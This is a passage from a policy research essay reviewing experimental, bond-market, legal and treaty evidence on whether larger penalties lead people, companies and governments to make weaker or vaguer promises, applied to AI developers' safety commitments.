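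People don't always choose small stakes, though. De Buisonjé had 137 students, mostly in their early twenties, try to reach a daily step target for 20 days. Some had to deposit €10, while others could choose any amount from €1 to €20. When the researchers added no money, letting students choose the amount raised sign-ups from 66% to 86%, and those who chose staked an average of €9.08, not significantly less than €10. The average was probably this high partly because the app advised students to pick an amount large enough to motivate them and because €20 is not a lot to lose. When the researchers promised to double students' deposits, the average stake rose to €16.12.

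Stakes may work less well when students choose them. Without the doubling, students who set their own stake met the target on 13.4 days, against 16.7 days for those who had to deposit €10. The difference faded when de Buisonjé allowed for factors such as how the app had set each student's target, so this evidence is weak.

### Do people also choose easy goals?

Most of these experiments cannot answer the question, because the researchers set the goal.

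| Contract | Who set the stake | Who set the goal | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quit smoking, Philippines | Smoker, at least 50 pesos | Researchers | 11% |
| Quit smoking, United States | Researchers, $150 | Researchers | 13.7% |
| Regular saving, Philippines | Saver, at least 150 or 250 pesos | Saver, before the offer of a penalty | 27% |
| Gym visits, United States | Researchers, $80 | Researchers, at three levels | 32% to 64% |
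| Daily steps, Netherlands, no doubling | Student, €1 to €20 | Researchers | 86% |

Only the savers wrote their own goals, and they did it before they heard about the penalty. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the prospect of a penalty makes people plan to save less.

The gym experiment comes closest to answering this question. With the same $80 at stake, 64% of members signed up for at least 8 visits in four weeks, 49% for at least 12 and 32% for at least 16. Multiplying each share by its goal gives 512 promised visits per hundred members for the 8-visit goal, 588 for the 12-visit goal and 512 for the 16-visit goal. Doubling the goal from 8 to 16 therefore did not increase the total number of visits promised. However, members chose from a menu of fixed offers, and many would have made some of these visits anyway.

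People can also choose a goal they would reach without help. Carrera and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaur and others with data-entry workers, in which over 90% of participants chose thresholds they would have exceeded anyway. By the definition used for AI developers, such a goal has no ambition, although it could still help on days when a worker would otherwise have slacked off. In some of the studies Carrera and colleagues cite, including the workplace gym experiment by Royer and others, the people with the fewest signs of a self-control problem were the most likely to sign.

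John's savings experiment gives another hint. The bank offered a quarter of the sample a second type of account, which locked up their money until a date or an amount they had chosen. Only 45% of these savers chose an amount, which they would have to work to reach, while the rest just had to wait for their date. John describes an earlier trial of the same account in which 62 of 202 clients chose an amount, and six of those 62 reached it within a year. Some savers must have had good reasons to prefer a date, such as school fees due then.

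There is evidence on the other side too. Giné and colleagues mention an experiment by Ariely and Wertenbroch in which 37 of 51 business students set themselves binding coursework deadlines, although they were free not to. Lipman and colleagues cite work by Dizon-Ross and Zucker suggesting that people who know their own weaknesses may pick the more demanding incentive scheme when given a choice. They also cite studies of the website stickK, which found that its default settings affected how many users took up a deposit.

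The experiments described here make it plausible that people prefer goals they expect to meet, but they do not show that a larger stake makes people aim lower. A direct test would raise the stake for randomly chosen people, let everyone write their own goal, and compare the goals, and none of the experiments did this.

### When a looser commitment delivers more

Sometimes a weaker commitment achieves more because people are willing to use it. Karlan and Linden (2025), in *Loose knots*, tested a savings programme for school supplies in Uganda, randomly dividing 136 primary schools into three groups. In 39 schools, pupils' savings were returned at the end of term as a voucher that could be spent only on school supplies and services. In another 39, the savings were returned as cash that pupils could spend on anything, and the researchers set up a small market for supplies on the same day. The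 remaining 58 schools had no programme.

Pupils saved more in the cash account. In schools where the researchers also met parents to explain the programme, the cash account led to more spending on supplies and raised test scores by 0.10 standard deviations. That is a respectable gain for such a cheap programme, though it came from grammar and reading, with almost none in mathematics. The voucher account brought no such improvement.

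Neither account penalised pupils for failing to save, so the study compares rigid and flexible promises more than large and small forfeits. Karlan and Linden's explanation of the risk applies to both comparisons. A strict contract may control a person's later behaviour better, but the person may decline to take part because the contract makes no allowance for emergencies.

Other results point the opposite way. In an American experiment by Beshears and others, which Karlan and Linden cite, the savings account with the harshest penalty for early withdrawal attracted more deposits than gentler ones. John found a similar pattern with two accounts. Fewer people took the account with compulsory instalments than the one that only restricted withdrawals, 27% against 42%. Yet by their goal date, people offered the account with compulsory instalments had saved 585 pesos more than the control group,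 while those offered the looser account had saved only 148 pesos more. Of the looser account's clients, 79% never added anything after the opening deposit.

The stricter contract did better among Philippine savers but worse in Uganda, and it did worse than a plain reward among American smokers. Strictness may help when it applies to the step where people usually fail. Philippine savers tended to stop paying in, and instalments addressed that. Ugandan pupils with a market in front of them may not have needed a voucher to buy a notebook.

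### Do the results apply to companies?

John studies only contracts that people sign to control themselves, and excludes those meant to influence somebody else. Almost every safety promise from an AI developer is meant to influence somebody else. A smoker puts down a deposit to resist a cigarette in three months' time, whereas a developer would do so mainly to get governments, customers and its own staff to believe it. A finding from the experiments should therefore apply to AI developers only if its cause is also present in a company.

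People who set their own stakes face uncertainty about the future. A gym member whose $80 depends on attendance loses it by staying at home when ill, even though that is the right decision. Carrera and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, even people who know they lack self-control should refuse every contract of this kind if there is a moderate chance that the task won't be worth doing. In one of their examples, people who expect to undervalue future benefits by a fifth or less want no such contract if the cost of going to the gym exceeds the benefit at least 20% of the time.

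By a rough estimate from their gym data, the 12-visit contract, which put $80 at stake, made sense only for members whose chance of missing the goal was below about 8%. It raised attendance by about 3.5 visits, which members valued at $1.78 each on average, so it was worth about $6 to them. With the researchers' higher estimate of what people lose by skipping a visit, $4.39, the limit rises to about 19%.

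A developer is in a similar position when it cannot tell whether a competitor will be close behind at release, as in the delay example. This reasoning doesn't depend on temptation, so it is the part of the evidence that applies best to companies. It doesn't provide a numerical estimate for them, though, because a developer that signs also benefits from being believed, a benefit the gym members didn't have.

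For the same reason, the 11% to 14% sign-up rate among smokers is a poor guide to how many developers would post a bond. No frontier developer appears to have posted one, but that is weak evidence that developers are especially reluctant. If each of the twelve companies with safety frameworks had the same 12% chance of signing as a typical smoker, there would still be about a one in five chance that none of them signed. Nobody is known to have offered them a standard contract either. Some reasons for refusing also do not apply to developers. De Buisonjé cites research linking people's income to the amount they would deposit, and $150 is a lot for many pharmacy workers, but a company that can pay for frontier training runs could afford a large bond.

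AI companies would probably choose small stakes too, but for a different reason. Savers chose weak penalties partly because they misjudged themselves. A company has lawyers to estimate what a breach would cost, so it is less likely to set too small a stake by accident. It may do so on purpose because, as in the delay example, it gains nothing from a stake larger than outsiders need to see. Executives also risk investors' money, not personal savings, which could lead to larger stakes unless the board objects.

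The high failure rates, 55% among the savers and 66% among the Philippine smokers, apply least to AI companies. If John is right about why people default, companies with good advice should resemble the savers who understood themselves, who signed contracts less often and kept them more often. But the people who write a safety policy in a calm year may not be the people who decide about a release during a race, and a safety team might want a forfeit to constrain its own executives later. A company in that position has something like a self-control problem, so the experiments apply to it more directly.

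Few of the experiments include rivals. In one of the two deposit groups in the American smoking trial, six smokers at a time each put down $150, the researchers added $450 per person, and those who quit shared the pot. About 15% accepted, compared with 13% for the ordinary deposit, and the two were about equally effective at getting people to quit. Smokers who quit gained when others in their group did not, whereas a developer that keeps its promise to delay can lose customers to a rival that breaks the same promise. Competition therefore discourages a developer from signing unless its rivals sign too.

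Companies may set easy goals more often than individuals do, though the evidence on individuals is thin. Smokers who stake a deposit on an easy target harm only themselves, because the deposit then does nothing to help them quit. A company with an easy target may still gain praise, contracts and lighter regulation if outsiders cannot tell how much the target demands.

People in the experiments could also refuse the contract, an option that a law may remove. Most did refuse, and they remained free to quit smoking or go to the gym without one. Developers covered by the California law cannot refuse the forfeit, but they can still lower the target or loosen the wording. The deposit experiments provide almost no evidence on how people use those options.

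## What happens to company targets when missing them costs money?

Companies that sell sustainability-linked bonds set their own targets and the financial penalty for missing them, and they publish both. This makes the bonds the closest corporate parallel to an AI developer that sets a financial penalty for breaking its own safety promise.

In October 2021 the food company General Mills borrowed $500 million through a ten-year bond at 2.25% interest. It promised to cut the greenhouse gases from its own operations and the energy it buys to 21% below their 2020 level by May 2025. If it failed, the interest rate would rise by 0.25 percentage points from April 2026, an increase investors call a step-up. This would cost General Mills $1.25 million a year until the bond matures, according to *Pricing of sustainability-linked bonds* (Feldhütter, Halskov and Krebbers, 2024).

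The penalty therefore depends on both the size of the step-up and how many years the bond has left after the deadline. A company can advertise a large step-up and still risk very little if the deadline comes shortly before the bond matures.

### Larger penalties go with later deadlines

In *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, a World Bank working paper, Ul Haq and Doumbia (2022) tested whether larger penalties came with later deadlines. They gathered all the sustainability-linked bonds issued up to the end of 2021 and kept the 208 with usable data on targets and penalties. For each penalty, they calculated how far through the bond's life the deadline fell. Their test controlled for the bond's length and credit rating and for the issuer's size, debts and stock market listing.

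An extra 0.25 percentage points of interest owed for missing a target went with a deadline that was later by about 11% of the bond's life. The result held with all the controls included, although missing data then cut the sample from 229 penalties to 79.

A later deadline can cancel much of the extra penalty from a larger step-up. On a hypothetical ten-year, $1 billion bond with a step-up of 0.25 percentage points and a deadline after six years, a miss costs the company $2.5 million a year for the remaining four years, or $10 million. Doubling the step-up would raise this to $20 million. If the deadline also moves back by 11% of the bond's life, only 2.9 years remain and the company owes $14.5 million. The later deadline cancels just over half of the increase, so the larger step-up still raises the penalty, but by much less than it appears to.

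A late deadline reduces the total penalty for missing a target because the higher interest rate applies for less of the bond's life. This is easy to overlook because the advertised rate increase has grown. Ul Haq and Doumbia suspect that companies choose late deadlines to limit what they would have to pay. Two other results fit that explanation. Some bonds lower the interest rate when the company succeeds, and their deadlines came 36% of the way through the bond's life on average, compared with 57% for penalties. Companies seem to want savings to start early and penalties to start late, though the sample contained only 19 rewards of this kind. Companies with higher carbon dioxide emissions also set later deadlines.

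These findings are correlations, because nobody assigned the penalties at random. Deadlines could affect penalties instead of the reverse. Investors who see a late deadline might ask for a larger step-up because it would apply to fewer interest payments. A late deadline can also accompany a harder target, since a company can promise a deeper cut by 2030 than by 2025. Ul Haq and Doumbia did not study how difficult the targets were, so their results cannot show whether companies facing larger penalties set easier targets.

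The evidence on early repayment, another possible way out, is weaker. A company can avoid most of the extra interest by repaying a bond soon after missing its target. About 65% of the bonds allowed early repayment, but most of those either required the company to compensate investors for the lost interest or allowed repayment only in the last few months. That left 40 bonds, or 19%, on which early repayment could save the company much money. Such terms were not significantly more common on bonds with larger penalties. The Climate Bonds Initiative's 2024 report *Sustainability-Linked Bonds* also cites research that found repayment rights to be about as common in comparable ordinary bonds.

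Some bonds contain escape clauses. Climate Bonds Initiative, a non-profit that promotes climate investment, describes clauses that excuse the penalty if a change in law caused the miss, and others that leave newly acquired businesses out of the calculation. Godemer writes in *Sustainability-Linked Bonds Have Long Road to Drive Impact* that the bonds are "riddled with exit clauses" and that some cap the penalty or delay it for years after the deadline. Neither source shows that companies add more of these clauses when the penalty is larger.

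### Why the penalties are small

Feldhütter and colleagues examined 427 bonds with a step-up issued between 2018 and March 2024. The step-up was 0.25 percentage points in 52% of them, less in 28%, and more in 18%. The Climate Bonds Initiative estimated that the average bond put about $10 million at risk over its life, and that most put much less at risk. If General Mills missed the targets on both its bond and a similar loan, its yearly interest bill would rise by about 0.5%. But Godemer reports that the ten most exposed issuers together faced more than $1 billion in penalties.

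Penalties may be small partly because investors pay little for the promise itself. Feldhütter and colleagues isolated this reward by studying bonds whose penalty goes to charity or carbon offsets. Investors in these bonds gain nothing financially when the company misses its target, so any extra they pay must be for the sustainability label. The label lowered the interest rate by only 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points, which would save a company borrowing $500 million between $50,000 and $100,000 a year. As in the delay example, a company that gains little from being believed has little reason to accept a large penalty.

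An earlier study by Kölbel and Lambillon found that bonds with a penalty for missing a target had interest rates about 0.29 percentage points lower than ordinary bonds, while the average penalty was 0.27 points. If that were right, a company could miss its target and still save money. But the ordinary bonds in that study were issued about a year and a half earlier on average, and market interest rates can change a lot in that time. Feldhütter and colleagues made a better comparison, using bonds from the same company on the same day, and found that the discount was smaller than the penalty.

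Lefournier (2023), in *The design flaw in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, argues that a large step-up, the rise in a bond's interest rate if the company misses its target, suits neither side. Investors accept a slightly lower initial rate in return for the chance of a step-up. If the step-up is large, a company that misses its target pays heavily, while investors in a company that meets its target earn less than they would on an ordinary bond. Both sides can avoid this risk by keeping the step-up small, which would keep penalties low even if every company intended to meet its target.

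### How demanding are the targets?

Feldhütter and colleagues also estimated how likely the companies were to miss their targets. They took the few years of past figures that the companies publish, measured the trend and how much the figures varied around it, and projected both to the deadline. The average chance of missing was 39% if companies carried on as before and 14% if they improved twice as fast. Feldhütter and colleagues conclude that companies set targets that are easy to reach.

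This comes close to measuring ambition, because it compares the target with what the company was already doing. A target that a company has a 61% chance of meeting without extra effort is only slightly demanding. The estimates are rough for any single company, which may have only three or four years of data, so the average is more reliable than the individual figures.

Climate Bonds Initiative instead assessed whether targets were consistent with keeping global warming well below 2°C, and only 14% of 768 bonds passed. Most of the 663 that did not pass failed for reasons other than weak targets: 320 had no target for greenhouse gases, 200 covered only part of the relevant emissions, and 84 did not disclose enough about their targets. Only 39 failed because the target was wholly or partly too weak for the climate goal. The number of bonds with weak targets is probably higher, because the assessors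 stopped at the first failed test.

The 200 bonds with partial coverage matter most for AI. Many of the companies that sold them left out the emissions of their suppliers and customers, which make up most of the total in some industries. A company can promise a 50% cut and keep the promise by choosing which emissions to count. Climate Bonds Initiative also found that companies had already met a few of the targets on the day they sold the bonds.

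The penalties may not be why these targets are easy, because companies may set easy targets even when no money is at stake. To show that the penalties were the cause, a study would need to compare these targets with ones that similar companies set without penalties, and neither Feldhütter and colleagues nor Climate Bonds Initiative did so.

### Did the bonds change what companies did?

The best evidence for the bonds is about emissions rather than promises. In *The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022) compared the emissions intensity (emissions adjusted for the size of the business) of companies before and after they issued such a bond with that of companies that had not issued one. After issuing, companies cut their emissions intensity six or seven percentage points a year faster than the others. The average yearly cut was about 6%, so issuers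 roughly doubled the usual pace.

Issuers began cutting faster only after they issued the bond, which suggests they were not already cutting faster than other companies. The effect was stronger among companies that issued more than one bond and among more profitable companies. Berrada and colleagues conclude that, for the average issuer, the penalty is large enough, relative to the cost of meeting the target, to be an incentive to meet it.

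The size of the penalties doesn't easily explain that. A company is unlikely to double its rate of decarbonisation to save $1.25 million a year. It is more plausible that some companies had already decided to close a coal plant or buy renewable power, and sold the bond shortly before the results showed. The improvement would then follow the bond sale even if the penalty had no effect. Bad publicity from missing a target might also matter more to companies than the extra interest. Berrada and colleagues did not compare large penalties with small ones, so their result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the money. It does show that companies can make large improvements alongside modest promises with small penalties.

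### What happened when companies missed

The Italian energy company Enel is the largest issuer of these bonds. Enel's *Sustainability-Linked Financing Report* lists bonds whose interest rates depended on cutting emissions to 148 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour of electricity in 2023. Enel emitted 160 grams, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024), and the interest rate rose by 0.25 percentage points on ten bonds worth about $11 billion. Bloomberg's *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds* puts the total cost at about €83 million. Feldhütter and colleagues calculate that the increase adds 0.44% to Enel's interest bill in a single year.

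Enel blamed its missed target on the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. GlobalCapital's *After its step-up, Enel should issue an SLB* gives the same explanation, adding that the Italian and Spanish governments made power companies burn more coal than they had planned. Goetz and Scott called this kind of event a regret contingency. An escape clause for changes in law might have spared Enel the penalty. According to GlobalCapital, the miss did not damage Enel's reputation, which would probably have hurt the company more than the money did.

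Euromoney's *An issuer missing its targets means that SLBs work* reports that Greece's Public Power Corporation missed a 2022 target, and S&P Global (2023) reports what this cost the company. The hotel group Accor missed two targets for 2025, according to Business Travel News Europe's *Air France KLM and Accor to pay bond penalties after missing climate goals*.

| Company | Year of the missed target | Step-up | Extra interest |
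|---|---|---|---|
| Public Power Corporation | 2022 | 0.5 points | About €4 million a year |
| Enel | 2023 | 0.25 points on each of ten bonds | About €83 million in total |
| Accor | 2025 | 0.125 points for each of two targets | €1.75 million in each of 2027 and 2028 |

Defenders of the bonds treat these misses as good news. The pensions magazine IPE reported that analysts at Sustainable Fitch told investors Enel's miss proved the target "was ambitious in the first place". In *Jakob Thomä… in defence of sustainability-linked bonds*, Thomä argues that if the bonds really gave companies something for nothing, more companies would issue them and fewer would miss their targets. He adds that the usual consequence of missing a climate target is a little bad press, so even a small rise in borrowing costs is progress.

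His last point is right, but the others prove less than he thinks. A miss shows that success was uncertain, but not that the target required more than the company would have done anyway. A war, for example, can make a company miss an easy target. Feldhütter and colleagues estimate that most targets are easy and that between one in seven and two in five companies would still miss theirs. A small market doesn't show that the targets are hard either. If the sustainability label saves only 0.01 or 0.02 percentage points of interest, even an easy target may not be worth the cost of the reporting.

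Evidence is growing as more bonds reach the deadlines for their targets. Over 250 did so in 2025, compared with roughly 24 the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Hundreds of Companies Have to Meet ESG Goals This Year or Pay Up* (2025). An executive at the investment firm PIMCO says in Sustainable Investor's *Missed targets show a debt market in transition* that most of these bonds remain on track.

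### Did issuers promise less afterwards?

Enel did not obviously promise less after missing its target. In January 2024, after the year of the miss had ended but before Enel confirmed the result, it sold a bond with the same 0.25-point step-up and a target of 125 grams by the end of 2026, according to the company's release on FinancialReports. A 2021 bond had already committed Enel to 82 grams by 2030. A straight line from 160 grams in 2023 to 82 grams in 2030 passes through about 127 grams in 2026, so the new target kept Enel on course for the old one. But Enel is only one company, and its market position gives it a special reason to look committed.

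Other companies may be lowering their targets. IPE's *Sustainability-linked bond market looks for 2026 breakthrough* predicts that issuers will set "more realistic ambitions" after missing earlier targets. If they do, it will be the clearest example in this market of companies lowering a target because a miss cost them money. It would still be unclear how much of the change came from caution about penalties and how much from a better understanding of what they could achieve.

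Many companies have stopped issuing these bonds. Sales fell from $112 billion in 2021 to $76 billion in 2022, on Lefournier's figures. They fell by another 24% in 2025, according to an industry estimate in ISS-Corporate's *Sustainable Finance Market Highlights* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, AFME's *ESG Finance Report* (2026) counted only €0.52 billion of new bonds in Europe, down almost 90% from a year earlier, while sales of green, social and similar bonds fell by under 8%. One quarter is a short period, and a single large issuer can change the total.

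The decline began before any large issuer had paid a penalty, so penalty payments cannot have started it. ABN AMRO's *Sustainability-linked bond market at a crossroads* attributes it to rising interest rates, a weak economy and doubts about credibility. IEEFA's *Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (2025) also links the slowdown to closer scrutiny of the bonds. If investors had stopped finding easy targets credible, companies would have gained less by setting them, and the easiest targets should have disappeared first.

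Figures from the Climate Bonds Initiative fit this. The share of new bonds consistent with its climate goal rose to 35% by value in the first eleven months of 2023, compared with 17% for the whole market since 2018. But part of the rise came from Chile's government, which issued five large bonds that year, and the figures stop before the steepest fall in sales. The market therefore probably lost more empty promises than useful ones through November 2023.

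### Canada: the cost of an unproven claim

Canada's 2024 greenwashing law penalised unproven environmental claims, not missed targets. In the most visible changes that followed, companies withdrew promises entirely, as when an oil sands group cleared its website. Other companies rewrote their claims, which might have meant lowering a target, using vaguer wording or adding a condition. Nobody appears to have classified the revisions this way.

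The evidence that the law caused the deletions is fairly strong for the oil sands group, which acted as the law passed and gave it as the reason. The evidence is much weaker for companies in general, because nobody has counted climate claims before and after the law both at companies it covers and at similar companies it doesn't. Without that comparison, it is hard to separate the law's effect from a wider loss of interest in climate promises.

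It is even harder to say whether the lost claims were useful, but the design of the law offers a clue. A duty to prove claims falls hardest on distant and demanding goals, including honest ones. A company can have a bottle tested to show that it is half recycled plastic, but it can support a pledge to reach net zero emissions by 2050 only with a plan.

The partial rollback of March 2026 offers a test. If companies now restore their old targets and spend money on the projects behind them, the law was probably suppressing real commitments. If they restore only the web pages, it was mostly suppressing advertising. If the pages stay blank, there are several possible explanations, including that companies still fear the remaining parts of the law.

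### Lawsuits and company forecasts

Researchers have studied American companies' forecasts of their own profits for much longer. Companies choose whether to publish these forecasts and how precise to make them. If a company predicts a good year and then falls short, its share price may drop and shareholders may sue, arguing that the forecast misled them. A forecast is not a promise, but the company faces a similar choice between saying something useful that could cost it money and saying less.

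In 1995 Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, which created a safe harbour that protects companies from shareholder claims for damages over forecasts. A company is protected if it labels the statement as a forecast and gives meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong, or if the shareholders cannot prove that it knew the forecast was false.

Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms*, studied 523 companies in computer hardware, software and pharmaceuticals. After the act, more of them published forecasts of sales and earnings, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was generally greater among companies at higher risk of a lawsuit, as we would expect if the safe harbour caused it. But the act applied to the whole country at once,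 so there was no unaffected group to compare with, and the technology boom of the late 1990s may also have encouraged companies to publish forecasts.

Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, found that companies disclosed less after shareholders sued them over their disclosures, even though the safe harbour was already in force. This is weaker evidence about the threat of lawsuits, because a company that has just been sued has usually had bad news as well, and its managers may have less to say or less confidence in their predictions.

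The most convincing causal evidence comes from state laws. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on the company's behalf. Because the states acted in different years, *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) could compare companies in states that had changed their law with companies elsewhere at the same time. Companies published more earnings forecasts once these lawsuits became harder to bring. The lawsuits differ from the kind the 1995 act dealt with, but the study supports the idea that legal risk can lead companies to say less.

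Other research finds that legal risk can instead lead companies to disclose more. Skinner (1994), in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News*, argued that companies announce bad results early partly to avoid being sued for hiding them. Houston, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, studied court rulings that unexpectedly changed the risk of a lawsuit and found that companies issued fewer forecasts when the risk fell and more when it rose. Shareholders can sue over silence as well as over a wrong prediction, so more legal risk can lead a company to say either more or less. A law that punishes only what a company says, as Canada's did, creates no such pressure to speak.

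In this research, companies that promised less mostly did so by making fewer forecasts. The safe harbour also had a drawback, because it encouraged companies to surround each forecast with warnings, which are a mild form of escape clause. Whether the missing forecasts would have been useful depends on which companies stopped making them. Those that shareholders had sued may have made less trustworthy forecasts, while those that began forecasting when lawsuits became harder had presumably been holding back forecasts they were willing to make. Investors find out within a year or so whether a forecast was accurate, and can trust the next one less if it wasn't. Outsiders can rarely check a climate target for 2050 that quickly, or a developer's promise about a dangerous capability that no model has yet reached.

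## Do binding treaties promise less than non-binding ones?

Governments have made promises to each other about pollution, tariffs and weapons for far longer than AI companies have published safety frameworks. Some of these promises are in binding treaties and others are in non-binding political declarations, so the record might show whether governments promise less when breaking a promise has greater consequences. The comparison is imperfect because even binding treaties seldom carry a fine. A government that misses a pollution target usually loses some of its reputation, or some cooperation from other governments, and it can lose both by breaking a political declaration too. Making a promise binding therefore increases the consequences of breaking it, but often not by much.

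### Do states comply because treaties are easy?

In the early 1990s several scholars of international law and politics argued that enforcement matters little to treaties. They pointed out that states kept most of their agreements, although hardly any agreement punished a breach. They blamed most failures on unclear rules, governments that lacked the money or staff to comply, and economic upheavals.

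Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, compared this reasoning to that of a school board member who wants to cut spending on music. She attends concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and in a rival district that made no cuts. The orchestras in both districts make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But orchestras choose their own music, and hers may have switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise write the treaties they have to keep.

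Downs and colleagues say that a compliance record means little unless we know how far the treaty makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. They call this depth, and it is the treaty equivalent of ambition.

Their argument for enforcement starts with two countries that tax each other's imports at 100% and agree to lower the rate. Both gain if both comply, but each can temporarily gain more by raising its tariff while the other complies. Deeper cuts increase this temptation faster than they increase the benefit of cooperating. The only deterrent is that the other country will abandon the agreement too. In a numerical example, abandoning it for two periods is enough to protect a tariff cut of 5%, but even abandoning it forever cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%. States that won't punish one another can therefore sustain only shallow agreements, just as the firm in the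 delay example needed a larger forfeit to make a longer promise believable.

Many of the treaties that Downs and colleagues examined fit this account. SALT II, an arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%, roughly what both sides had planned. Most of the cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol, which required them. As world trade agreements grew steadily deeper, enforcement grew stronger too. Under the old rules, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling. The talks that lowered trade barriers further also created the World Trade Organization, which authorises retaliation unless its members unanimously object.

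Governments negotiated the deeper cuts and the tougher enforcement together, so the timing doesn't prove that either depended on the other. One exception to this pairing is a 1987 arms control treaty, which eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles without providing any punishment for a breach. Downs and colleagues discount the deep arms agreements of that period because the Soviet system was disappearing, but the Soviet Union lasted four more years after signing this one.

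Downs and colleagues explain why governments hesitate to agree to harsh penalties, even if deep agreements need them. Trade ministers know that a recession may bring intense pressure to protect some industry, but they can't tell when. They therefore prefer penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat in an emergency. The firm in the delay example would also choose a modest forfeit and pay it in a close race.

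### Why states may promise more when nothing binds them

Victor agrees in *Enforcing International Law* that shallow treaties explain most of the good compliance. In 1985 European governments promised to cut sulphur emissions 30% below 1980 levels, and several had already met that target by about the time they signed because they were cleaning up city air. The United States led the effort for the 1972 treaty against dumping the most radioactive waste at sea after passing a national law against it.

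Victor also describes states that feared a penalty and weakened it while keeping their targets. Governments agreed on most of the Montreal Protocol's limits before deciding how to enforce them, and countries that worried about enforcement would then accept only a soft enforcement procedure. Victor gives an example of a proposal that could never win agreement, in which governments promise to leave all wetlands in their natural state or lose $1 billion held in escrow. Under the actual wetlands treaty, a country can comply by listing one site and making a minimal effort to protect it.

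Money still changed behaviour in the ozone case, though it came from outside the treaty. In 1995, Russia, Ukraine and three other countries reported that they could not meet their obligations. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, then refused to pay for new ozone projects there until the treaty's committee had approved a plan for each country. According to Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, this decision was critical to getting them back on track to meet their obligations.

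Raustiala goes further than Victor and argues that states sometimes promise more when the promise is not binding. Governments around the North Sea made both binding and non-binding promises about marine pollution. The non-binding ones set percentage cuts for major pollutants and were far more ambitious, and some of them later became binding. A 1988 treaty on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to acid rain, committed its members only to freeze emissions, while a smaller group made a non-binding promise to cut them by 30%. Case studies suggest that this promise led to regulations that governments would not otherwise have introduced.

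Raustiala's explanation is that governments are often unsure what they can deliver, so they leave themselves a large margin for error when a promise is binding. Non-binding promises let them set ambitious goals and learn as they go.

The nitrogen oxides comparison has a weakness, because the countries that volunteered for 30% cuts were presumably the keenest to cut emissions. A treaty that also has to suit reluctant countries would be weaker whether or not it was binding. Raustiala calls the evidence suggestive and adds that non-binding promises seem to work best when senior officials regularly review progress, as they did in the North Sea.

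Both sides therefore expect a binding treaty with weak enforcement to be shallow. Downs and colleagues want stronger enforcement, while Raustiala doubts that states will often accept it and sees more promise in ambitious declarations with regular reviews.

### Kyoto and Paris

Climate policy has tried both binding and non-binding targets. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets for industrialised countries, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. Its members later agreed that a country that missed its target would have to make up the shortfall, plus another 30%, in the following period. But a country could avoid this penalty by refusing a target for that period or negotiating an easy one.

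The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Carnegie Council's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* attributes this partly to the binding targets, which the Senate would not have approved. Canada ratified, but its emissions ran far above its target, and in December 2011 it announced that it would withdraw. It left before the first period ended, so it never had to make up the excess in the second period. Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol but refused targets for the second period.

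Some of Kyoto's targets were also very easy. As *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* explains, Russia could measure its cuts against 1990, before the Soviet economy collapsed and its emissions fell with it. Countries that didn't abandon their first-period targets generally met them, some by buying credits from others. As with the orchestras, their compliance doesn't show that the targets were hard to meet.

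Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target, reports its progress, and faces no legal penalty if it misses the target. Nearly every country joined. Brookings' *Success of the Paris Agreement*, a 2022 commentary, reports that countries with long-term net-zero pledges produce about 70% of the world's emissions. It argues that if the targets were binding, diplomats might weaken them, or governments might stay out or leave.

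Countries' delivery on their pledges has been less impressive. According to Sachs (2019), many were by then falling short of even their modest first pledges. The 2022 commentary estimated that the world was on course for about 3°C of warming, which was better than the worst projections of a decade earlier but far above the Paris goal. The lack of penalties also did not keep every country in the agreement. President Trump announced an American withdrawal in 2017 and, after his successor had rejoined, ordered another in 2025.

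Kyoto probably had fewer members because its targets were binding. Comparing it with Paris can't show much about whether binding targets make countries more likely to keep their promises, because nobody knows what emissions would have been without the agreements, and clean energy became far cheaper in the years between them. Kyoto also set demanding targets for some countries, including Canada, so binding targets were not always easy ones.

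Differences among the Paris pledges are more informative. Tørstad and Wiborg (2023) analysed all the pledges and argue that governments promise less because they expect criticism at home and abroad if they fail. They found that democracies were more cautious than autocracies, which fits this explanation because voters can punish a government that breaks its word. This suggests that political penalties alone can lead governments to promise less, though democracies differ from autocracies in many other ways.

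Tørstad and Wiborg also found that vague pledges were less ambitious than precise ones. Vague wording can protect an ambitious promise, as in the delay example, but the Paris result suggests that governments more often use it to hide an unambitious one.

### Are bold pledges less credible?

Shortly after the Paris conference, *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested a simplified version of the Paris Agreement on 195 German students in groups of five. Each student received five black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and could keep them or contribute them to the group. Every chip contributed earned each member €0.05. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, each member lost €20. Every chip beyond 50 made the loss two percentage points less likely.

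A red chip beyond the fiftieth was therefore worth €0.45 to each student on average, or €2.25 to the whole group, but cost the student who gave it €1. The group earned the most if everyone contributed everything, but each student earned more by contributing less.

Each group chose a target, each student pledged a number of chips, and then the students contributed in two rounds. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. Some groups graded each member, as in school, either after the pledges, between the rounds or at the end. The grades had no effect on anyone's money.

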